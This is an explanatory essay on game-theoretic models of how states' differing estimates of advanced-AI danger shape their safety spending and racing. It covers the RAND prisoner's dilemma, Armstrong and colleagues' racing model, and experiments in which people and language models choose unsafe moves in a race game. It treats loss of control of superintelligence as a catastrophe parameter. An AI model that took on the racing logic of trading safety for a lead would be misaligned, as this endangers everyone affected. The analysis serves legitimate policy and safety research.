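# How disagreement about the danger of advanced AI shapes safety spending and racing between states

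## What states disagree about when they disagree about AI danger

Several governments want their country to be the first to build advanced artificial intelligence, and many researchers warn that such a system could cause a disaster. The literature calls this technology artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and artificial superintelligence if it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists the main fears: a system that its makers cannot control, non-experts who use AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that grows into conflict.

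Nobody has yet seen a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so governments have to act on estimates of the danger, and their estimates differ. The more danger a government expects, the more reason it has to slow its own programme and pay for precautions, though even one that expects great danger may hurry if it fears coming second. Most formal work on the problem uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

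### The states, their companies and the choices open to them

In late 2026 the leading states in AI are the United States and China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, build competitive models. In the rankings in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a composite index of benchmark tests and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six. The two sources differ much more on computing power.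 Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, while 80,000 Hours estimates roughly sixteen times.

A government can choose its safety spending, meaning how much money, computing power, staff and time go to lowering the risk of catastrophe instead of raising capability. It can also write rules for its companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers limits on computing power, limits on using AI to automate AI research, and a longer wait for safety tests before each public release. A release delay does not slow capability growth, because laboratories keep building in the meantime.

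States also disagree about how fast to develop AI overall. They can race, developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety, or show restraint, accepting slower progress for lower risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

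Finally, a government can offer its rival a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study one in which the leading state shares some of its technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

Companies make many of these decisions themselves, including how fast to train new systems and when to release them, and some set limits on their own development. Most models of rivalry between states nevertheless treat each state as one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies and can always speed up by moving resources away from risk reduction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the same simplification but acknowledge a limitation: an American governing party also competes at home, on a four-year electoral cycle, and what helps it win there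 may be bad for the country in the long run. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead model two profit-maximising firms, saying only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Treating a state as a single actor is a reasonable way to work out what would be in its interest, but a much weaker basis for predicting what its laboratories will do.

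### Two meanings of "threshold"

Writers on this subject use the word "threshold" for two quantities that have different units.

The catastrophe threshold is the level of capability above which a catastrophe becomes likely, given the safety measures in place. In Fudenberg and Koh's simple version, *A* is the capability of the most advanced system and *X* is a safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions. As long as *A* is no higher than *X*, the risk of disaster is zero. Once *A* passes *X*, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the chance of one either stays level or rises as the distance *D* = *A* − *X* grows. *X* rises at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than the top speed of AI development. A dangerous system can therefore become safe later without being changed.

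The switching point is the perceived harm of catastrophe above which a state prefers restraint to racing. It depends on what the state stands to gain or lose in the race. Roussel and colleagues call it a "catastrophic threshold", a term that is easy to confuse with the capability level. They measure the harm of losing control of a superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning the race safely, which they set at 1. A harm of 2 means that the catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

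Suppose, for example, engineers grade AI systems on a scale where today's best system scores 100, and two rival governments both believe catastrophe becomes likely at 150. A breakthrough in safety research then raises this catastrophe threshold to 180, so both countries can build further before the danger begins. But the perceived cost that would make either government give up the race has not changed, because winning is worth as much as before.

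If there is no breakthrough but the two governments sign a treaty to share the profits from AI, coming second hurts less, so less fear is enough to make each of them hold back. This lowers the switching point, but a system at 150 is as dangerous as before. News that "the threshold has fallen" is therefore bad if it means that systems become dangerous at a lower capability, and good if it means that states hold back at a lower level of fear.

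### Four beliefs that people run together

Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may disagree about where the catastrophe threshold lies, how probable a catastrophe is beyond it, how large the loss would be, or how hard safety is to achieve. Formal models keep at least some of these beliefs apart. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes the probability that AGI turns out safe as

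π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is the speed at which that research succeeds. With no research the probability of safety is zero. It rises towards 1 as the years pass, quickly at first and then more slowly. Tan calls the cost of a catastrophe *D* (a different quantity from Fudenberg and Koh's distance *D*), so the expected loss is (1 − π)*D*. There is no capability threshold in this formula, because Tan looks only at the decision to deploy one system, AGI, that is already powerful enough to be ruinous.

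A state's perceived danger is its estimate of the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss, whether or not that estimate is right. Two hypothetical states, North and South, are each deciding whether to build a system that scores 160 on the scale above. Racing to build it is worth 50 to each of them, and for now neither worries about what the other will do. North puts the catastrophe threshold at 150, the probability of catastrophe beyond it at 10 per cent and the loss at 1,000. Its perceived danger is therefore 100, which is more than the 50 it would gain by racing, so it holds back.

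South can share nearly all of this and still race. If it puts the threshold at 200, a system at 160 seems harmless. If it accepts a threshold of 150 but thinks the probability is 2 per cent, its perceived danger is 20. If it also accepts the 10 per cent but expects a loss of only 300, perhaps because it trusts engineers to shut the system down in time, its perceived danger is 30. South builds in all three cases, but changing its mind would take a different argument in each. For example, telling South how terrible a catastrophe would be won't help if it thinks the system cannot cause one.

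Beliefs about how hard it is to make AI safe have a different effect, because they concern what a state can do about the danger. Suppose that North and South agree on the other three points, and that the most advanced system is already past the threshold by a distance that takes one year to cover at top speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause has to last *D*/*g*, the distance past the threshold divided by the speed of safety research, for safety to catch up. If South thinks that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development and North thinks that it moves at a tenth, South expects to wait two years and North expects to wait ten.

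Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that North, the pessimist, is the less likely of the two to pause. A state that despairs about safety can act the same way as one that is indifferent to it. In the paper's model, a system above the threshold keeps producing risk during a pause, and the firm that pauses also gives up growth. When safety is too far behind, the leading firm prefers to keep racing. Slower safety progress also tends to shrink the range of conditions in which two firms can sustain a common slow pace.

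States can also agree on the perceived danger while disagreeing about the probability and size of the loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 both give an expected loss of 100. Governments with these two views would act alike today but might act differently as soon as new evidence arrived about the probability alone.

Two governments with identical fears may still behave differently because one places more value on the first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by getting advanced AI before its rival instead of after it. None of the four beliefs covers this advantage. Qian argues that American views about how large a lead is enough depend less on benchmark scores than on how threatening China seems.

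### A loss that falls on everyone

A shared catastrophe harms all states, whichever one causes it. By contrast, when a rocket explodes on the launch pad, the state that built it bears most of the loss and has good reason to test the next one properly, while a rival that waited loses nothing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the risk of a shared disaster when each state trades the safety of a new military technology against its performance in the race. Such a disaster can come from loss of control, but also from the accidental escalation of a crisis or uncontrolled proliferation, which are examples given in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of races between states.

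Sharing the loss weakens caution in two ways. First, a state that takes the risk keeps the benefits if it succeeds, while other countries bear part of the loss if it fails. In Tan's two-player game, each state counts only its own loss *D*, although together they lose 2*D*. Second, holding back no longer keeps a state safe, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway.

Tan takes this second point to the extreme conclusion that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on whether a state prefers to lead or follow. The state that deploys AGI first and the state that comes second both face an expected loss of (1 − π)*D*, so the term cancels when a government compares the two options. As an invented example, suppose deployment costs 10, the probability of safety is one half, and the second state gets nothing from a success. Leading beats following if AGI is worth more than 10/0.5 = 20, whether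 the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or a million. If the loss fell only on the state that acted, AGI would have to be worth more than (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120 when the loss is 100, and more than 1,020 when it is 1,000. Tan uses this second formula for a nuclear first strike, where a state that waits can expect to survive under the threat of retaliation.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only under the strong assumption that the rival will deploy in any case and with the same chance of disaster. If restraint by both states would prevent the catastrophe, its size matters again.

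### Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games

Whether both states will hold back depends on what each expects the other to do. The basic tool for analysing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because once both are there, neither wants to leave alone. The concept identifies these stable outcomes but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

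Abraham and colleagues use a game between two states, which can be illustrated by two market gardeners who share a well (the gardeners and their numbers are invented). Whoever gets a crop to market first earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both pump equally hard, each has an even chance of being first. A gardener who pumps hard while the neighbour pumps gently comes first three times out of four. Hard pumping by either one damages the well, and both must then pay for the repair. The table gives average earnings, yours first and your neighbour's second.

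| What the two of you do | Repair costs each of you 1 | Repair costs each of you 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pump gently | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| You pump hard, your neighbour gently | 9, 5 | 7, 3 |
| You pump gently, your neighbour hard | 5, 9 | 3, 7 |
| Both pump hard | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |

With the cheap repair, you do better by pumping hard whatever your neighbour does. You get 9 instead of 8 if your neighbour pumps gently, and 7 instead of 5 if your neighbour pumps hard. The same is true for your neighbour, so you both pump hard and get 7, when you could both have got 8 by pumping gently. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

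With the expensive repair, you now earn 8 by pumping gently against a gentle neighbour and only 7 by pumping hard, so you are no longer tempted to pump hard. Against a neighbour who pumps hard, you still do better to pump hard yourself, earning 5 instead of 3. It is a Nash equilibrium for both of you to pump gently, and another for both of you to pump hard. In a coordination game like this one, each side wants to match the other, and the obstacle to restraint is doubt about what the other will do.

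Abraham and colleagues give the condition that separates the two games. Let *A* be the payoff from getting AGI first and *B* the payoff from getting it second. Let *x* be the chance that a careful state still comes first against a racing rival, and let *c* be the cost that both states pay if either of them races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when *c* is the larger. The left side is what a state gains on average by racing against a careful rival. For the gardeners it is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and that is their switching point: a repair bill of 1 lies below it and a bill of 3 above. The states in this game pay *c* with certainty once one of them has raced and AGI arrives. To apply the condition to a catastrophe that may never happen, *c* has to stand for the perceived danger, the probability multiplied by the loss.

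Different decisions about AI may need to be modeled as different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI systems, treats a race for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

In the RAND game, both states have the same information and the same view of *c*. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may read the same evidence differently, which would change the payoffs they expect and the strategies they choose.

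## How a state's estimate of the danger sets its safety spending

Suppose only one country can build advanced AI. It has no rival to race, so its safety spending depends on how much danger it sees and how much of that danger spending can remove.

### One state with no rival

An invented example makes the calculation concrete. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the state spends nothing on safety, and let *D* be the loss. Each extra billion dollars removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left, so after the state has spent *s* the probability is

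*p*·e^(−*ks*),

where *k* measures how well safety money works. The state wants to keep the sum of its spending and its expected loss,

*s* + *p*·*D*·e^(−*ks*),

as low as possible. One more dollar lowers the expected loss by *k* times the loss that remains. The state should therefore keep spending until the remaining expected loss has fallen to 1/*k*, which happens at

*s** = ln(*k*·*p*·*D*)/*k*.

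If *k*·*p*·*D* is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the state should spend nothing.

If *k* is 0.5 per $1 billion, the first billion spent on safety removes about 39 per cent of the risk, and the next billion removes 39 per cent of what is left. If the loss is $10,000 billion and *p* is 10 per cent, the best amount to spend is $12.4 billion. This cuts the probability of catastrophe to 0.02 per cent and the expected loss from $1,000 billion to $2 billion. The total cost, including the remaining expected loss, is $14.4 billion.

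A real government would not know the true probability, so it would have to use its own estimate in the formula. The table gives the results for five estimates when the true probability is 10 per cent.

| Probability the state believes | Safety spending | True probability of catastrophe after spending | Spending plus true expected loss | Excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | nothing | 10% | $1,000bn | $986bn |
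| 0.1% | $3.2bn | 2% | $203bn | $189bn |
| 1% | $7.8bn | 0.2% | $27.8bn | $13.4bn |
| 10% (correct) | $12.4bn | 0.02% | $14.4bn | none |
| 100% | $17.0bn | 0.002% | $17.2bn | $2.8bn |

The state that puts the risk at 1 per cent thinks its spending has cut that risk to 0.02 per cent, but the remaining risk is ten times as high. In this example, a tenfold difference in estimated risk changes spending by only $4.6 billion, so someone comparing budgets of $7.8 billion and $12.4 billion might conclude that the two governments roughly agree about the danger. A state that gets the probability right but underestimates the loss tenfold underspends by the same amount.

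Underestimating the danger tenfold costs a state almost five times as much as overestimating it tenfold. A state that puts the danger at 100 per cent overspends by $4.6 billion, which reduces its expected losses by only $1.8 billion. One that puts it at 1 per cent saves $4.6 billion but adds $18 billion to its expected losses.

This asymmetry depends on the assumption that each billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, however much the state has already spent. Suppose instead that the probability falls to *p*/(1 + *as*), where *a* is another measure of how effective the spending is. A state with a large budget then has to double it to halve the remaining risk, and the two tenfold errors cost exactly the same. Overestimating is also the worse error if the danger is tiny. If the true probability were 0.01 per cent, the best spending would be zero, and a state that believed it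 was 10 per cent would waste about $11 billion.

The formula also counts only the expected loss, so a government that is especially averse to ruin would spend more. It assumes that a state gives up only money for safety, which is no longer true once the state has a rival to race against.

### When safety looks easy

A state can be right about the danger and still spend too little because it overestimates how much its engineers can reduce it. Suppose it correctly believes that *p* is 10 per cent but thinks that *k* is 1, so that it expects each billion to remove 63 per cent of the remaining risk instead of the true 39 per cent. It spends $6.9 billion and expects to be left with a risk of 0.01 per cent. The actual remaining risk is 0.32 per cent, about sixteen times what the best choice would leave. The mistake costs $24 billion, compared with $13.4 billion for the state that underestimated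 the danger tenfold.

As a state becomes more pessimistic about what safety spending can achieve, it at first spends more. A state that puts *k*, the effectiveness of that spending, at 0.25 spends $22 billion, because it expects to need more money for the same result. Spending rises to about $368 billion as safety looks harder, then falls. A state that thinks each billion removes less than 0.1 per cent of the risk spends nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's despairing firm keeps racing for a similar reason, but this state gives up on safety even without a competitor.

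In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies a more realistic problem with a single decision-maker, a regulator who decides how an AI laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so doing much of it early helps. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use over an 18-month period of rapid progress. If development at full speed carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, this sacrifice lowers the probability to 51 per cent, and if it carries a 25 per cent probability, to 14 per cent.

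The same price buys 24 percentage points of safety in one case and 11 in the other, so a state that believes the higher figure has more reason to pay it. Gan's starting probabilities are assumptions, not estimates. Even so, the large risks that remain are a useful corrective to the invented example, where $12 billion removes almost all of the danger.

### Adding a rival

In a race, taking more care also lowers a state's chance of coming first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of this, which several later papers extend. It has *n* teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The variable *s* is a level of safety, not a sum of money.

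The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It is the first-mover advantage as a fraction of the gap between success and disaster, so at *e* = 0.4 a rival's success is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

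The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. That point will seldom change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always can if they range from 0 to 1.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium in three situations.

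**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*e* to it. Against that, it makes its own AI more dangerous by ε in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. These two effects balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

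**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*e*·*n* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak teams cut corners, so a disaster is most likely when every team happens to be weak.

**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** Now only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. Once the leader's safety has dropped to

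*s* = Δ/*e*,

the runner-up no longer gains by trying, and the leader can stop there. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

The next table puts some invented values for two teams into the published formulas.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, own capability known | Disaster risk, all capabilities known |
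|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the risk is always lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind. A team in that position has little idea whether cutting corners will help. Either of the other two columns can show the higher risk. More competitors usually increase the risk. In the second row, it rises from zero with two teams to 60 per cent with five, even when no team knows its position.

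Every team knows that a safety level of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster, but the leader chooses it anyway because more care would let the runner-up overtake. The lone state above, by contrast, underestimated the danger, and would have paid to remove nearly all of the risk if it had believed in it.

Beliefs about the size of the loss from a disaster enter the model through enmity, which is the loss from coming second divided by the difference in value between success and disaster. Suppose every team decides that a disaster would be so much worse than it thought that this difference doubles, while coming second is no worse than before. Enmity then halves, and a leader with a given gap can double its safety level, up to the maximum.

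Sharing the prize also lowers enmity, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If firms pledge half, and each considers a donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625 in their formula. With a gap of 0.5, the winner's safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 20 per cent. This depends on the winner keeping its promise once it has become very powerful, a difficulty that Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

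### What happens when states learn each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a race between two states in which luck also matters. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, measures how reliably a lead in performance turns into victory. A state that leads by 0.2, for instance, wins about 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and about 88 per cent when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning more.

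Early atomic research was not very decisive in this sense. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and they put far more money into finishing it. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

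Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. If the states learn they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from taking risks, and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn they are close, both cut safety sharply, since a small advantage could decide the race.

The second effect is strongest when the race is decisive. As luck matters more, two states that know they are level have much less reason to cut corners, and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength respond more slowly because they expect a wider gap, and a weak state may keep taking risks against a rival it could never catch. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The race is still safest when states do not know even their own capability, but a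 government could hardly choose this.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the United States Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans built quickly, and in 1961 they learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in full public view and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, hurried the American programme along. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not test the theory.

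*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that takes place over time. Both states gradually learn how to use a technology, and in each period each can deploy the most powerful version it has, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

In this version, a close race can be safer. If enmity is high and the trailing state's technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, that state takes a risk on the technology before it knows how to make it safe. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at lower risk, so it becomes more careful. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state's technology is poor, that state waits, and the danger rises as it closes the gap. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower gap always makes the winner more dangerous when capabilities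 are public, but the teams in that model choose only once and cannot wait to learn more.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above 17 per cent, the trailing state can be content to hold off, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. Engineers who lower the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each deployment is safer, because states now deploy when they would have waited. A government that merely came to *believe* the technology was safer would have the same reason to deploy, even though the actual risk had not fallen.

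None of these results about information concerns disagreement about danger, because the states may be unsure who is stronger but know how much risk goes with each level of safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to studying such disagreement in an extension that varies how bad states consider a disaster. The worse states consider it on average, the safer the race becomes, or at least it becomes no more dangerous. A state also takes less care when its rival is less cautious, which matters a great deal when rivals hold different beliefs about the danger.

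### Whether people choose more safety when the risk is higher

All of this assumes that people who see more danger will spend more on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar idea with real players. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

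The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the players knew. This maximum was 10 per cent for some pairs, 60 per cent for others and 90 per cent for the rest.

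These differences in risk ought to affect players' choices. In a game of average length, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent.

People chose Unsafe in 64.0 per cent of decisions at the 10 per cent level, 55.8 per cent at the 60 per cent level and 56.4 per cent at the 90 per cent level. Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they would compare the 60 and 90 per cent levels, and they found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people played. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is statistically significant in a simple test, but the evidence is shaky. Over two thirds of that group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group, and the difference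 is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal traits.

The opponent's previous move was a much better guide to what a player would choose. In one of Fernández Domingos and Han's analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players' appetite for gambling, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, has weaker support. It holds mainly when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and even then it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All of these patterns come from exploratory work that the researchers did after their original hypotheses had failed.

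The experiment undermines the idea that a higher risk is enough to make people more cautious. Raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference, even though the players would bear the whole loss themselves, and a rival's last move seemed to matter more. This doesn't justify concluding that governments ignore danger, because the players had only a couple of pounds at stake and knew the exact odds, which no government does. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a shared catastrophe would hit the rival too.

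Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI language models. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose Unsafe at rates from 17 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time, and people 56 per cent. The models also reacted differently to risk. The stated maximum best predicted the choices of two of the Gemini models, while the opponent's previous move best predicted those of Claude Sonnet 5 and of people.

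Neither people nor models played as theory predicted. Pham and colleagues compare them with a theoretical model in which successful strategies spread through a population. In its main version, Unsafe play is 99.2 per cent at the lowest risk, 98.0 per cent at the middle risk and 1.9 per cent at the highest. People's Unsafe play did not drop this sharply between 60 and 90 per cent risk. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit when they allow for much more random behaviour.

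The language models are a poor stand-in for governments, and it is not clear that they could all work out the payoffs in the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules before it played. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but got only 17 per cent of the expected-payoff calculations right. The larger models may well do better, but they were not given this test. If a model can repeat the stated risk but cannot calculate how it affects the expected payoff, its choices are weak evidence of how a state would weigh the same danger.

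## When fear of catastrophe stops a race and when it does not

Two governments can agree completely about the danger of advanced AI and still race to build it. Whether they race depends on how much each could gain by racing and how the danger changes if only one holds back. In the models in this part of the literature, both rivals have the same beliefs, so the models don't show what happens when one is more worried than the other.

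### The gain from racing

In the RAND game, which the two gardeners illustrated, the outcome turns on whether the cost *c* that both states pay if either races is larger than what a state gains on average by racing. This racing gain, *G*, depends on the payoffs from getting AGI first and second, *A* and *B*, and on *x*, the chance that a careful state still beats a racing one:

*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

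Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3 (all invented values). Racing then adds 20 percentage points to a state's chance of winning a prize of 80, so *G* is 16. The table shows what a state earns on average when the loss from catastrophe is low and when it is high.

| What the two states do | Average payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 76 − *c* | 66 | 16 |
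| It holds back and its rival races | 44 − *c* | 34 | −16 |
| Both race | 60 − *c* | 50 | 0 |

When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful. When *c* is 60, it is a coordination game, in which each state does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, racing lowers a state's payoff from 60 to 16. If the rival races, the state gets 0 by racing too and −16 by being careful.

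In general, racing changes a state's payoff by *G* − *c* if the rival is careful and by *G* if the rival races. One game therefore becomes the other at *c* = *G*. But if both states are racing, neither gains by being careful alone, however large *c* is.

When *c* is larger, a state needs less trust in its rival to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, it expects to gain *G* − *tc* by racing, so it should hold back when *t* is greater than *G*/*c*. Raising *c* from 20 to 60 lowers this threshold from 80 to 27 per cent.

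Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the states choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to race for ever if the other starts. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any one round, and careful and fast development earn the same in the meantime. A state that starts racing leads for only one round before its rival matches it, so its expected gain is a tenth of 16, or 1.6, but the race it starts will eventually cost both states *c*. The condition for restraint then becomes *c* > 1.6, so even a cost of 10 is enough to prevent a race.

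The threat works only if each state can see that the other has started to race. It also weakens as AGI gets closer, because a head start may well decide the race before the rival can respond. If the chance of arrival in the next round is 80 per cent, *c* has to exceed 12.8.

### Whether holding back means going slower or not building at all

Much of the public argument assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the next decade of AI has reportedly influenced American policy circles, wrote that a safety treaty would be very unstable because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, a social media commentator, argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

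*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, models the race as a different game from RAND's. In RAND's game, somebody always builds AGI, so caution only slows a state down. If both sides hold back in the post's game, nobody builds superintelligence and the status quo continues.

Let *w* be the value of winning with a safe system, *d* the loss from doom and *q* the probability that the winner loses control. A state that builds while its rival holds back expects (1 − *q*)*w* − *qd*. This is worse than nothing when

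*q* > *w*/(*w* + *d*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of doom passes 10 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The formula does not include the cost of losing the race, so the post is right that fear of losing can never turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a state fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the probability of doom is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5, it has to be at least 71 per cent sure. Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore a good reason to doubt that states will reach an agreement, even if both would want to keep one once it was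 made.

### What a state can achieve by pausing alone

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state can reduce the danger by holding back against a racing rival, whereas in the RAND game it cannot. In their model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and maximise safety, and the risk depends only on the winner's choice. A winner that paused is completely safe, while one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win, but its chance is lower.

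Four variables determine the outcome. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, relative to a safe win, is *C*. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the result can differ from what we would expect from the capability gap.

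Each state now has two switching points, one against a rival that pauses and a higher one against a rival that races. For two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas in the paper put them at 1.59 and 8.86. This gives three of the paper's four outcomes:

- When *C* is below 1.59, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption.
- Between 1.59 and 8.86, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as in the RAND coordination game. They call this Trust.
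- Above 8.86, both pause, and neither needs any assurance about the other. They call this Safe Harmony.

Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the RAND game. It exists because a state that pauses alone still wins 18 per cent of the time, and its victory is safe, so its pause cuts the risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent. If the disaster would be bad enough, even this small reduction is worth a lower chance of winning.

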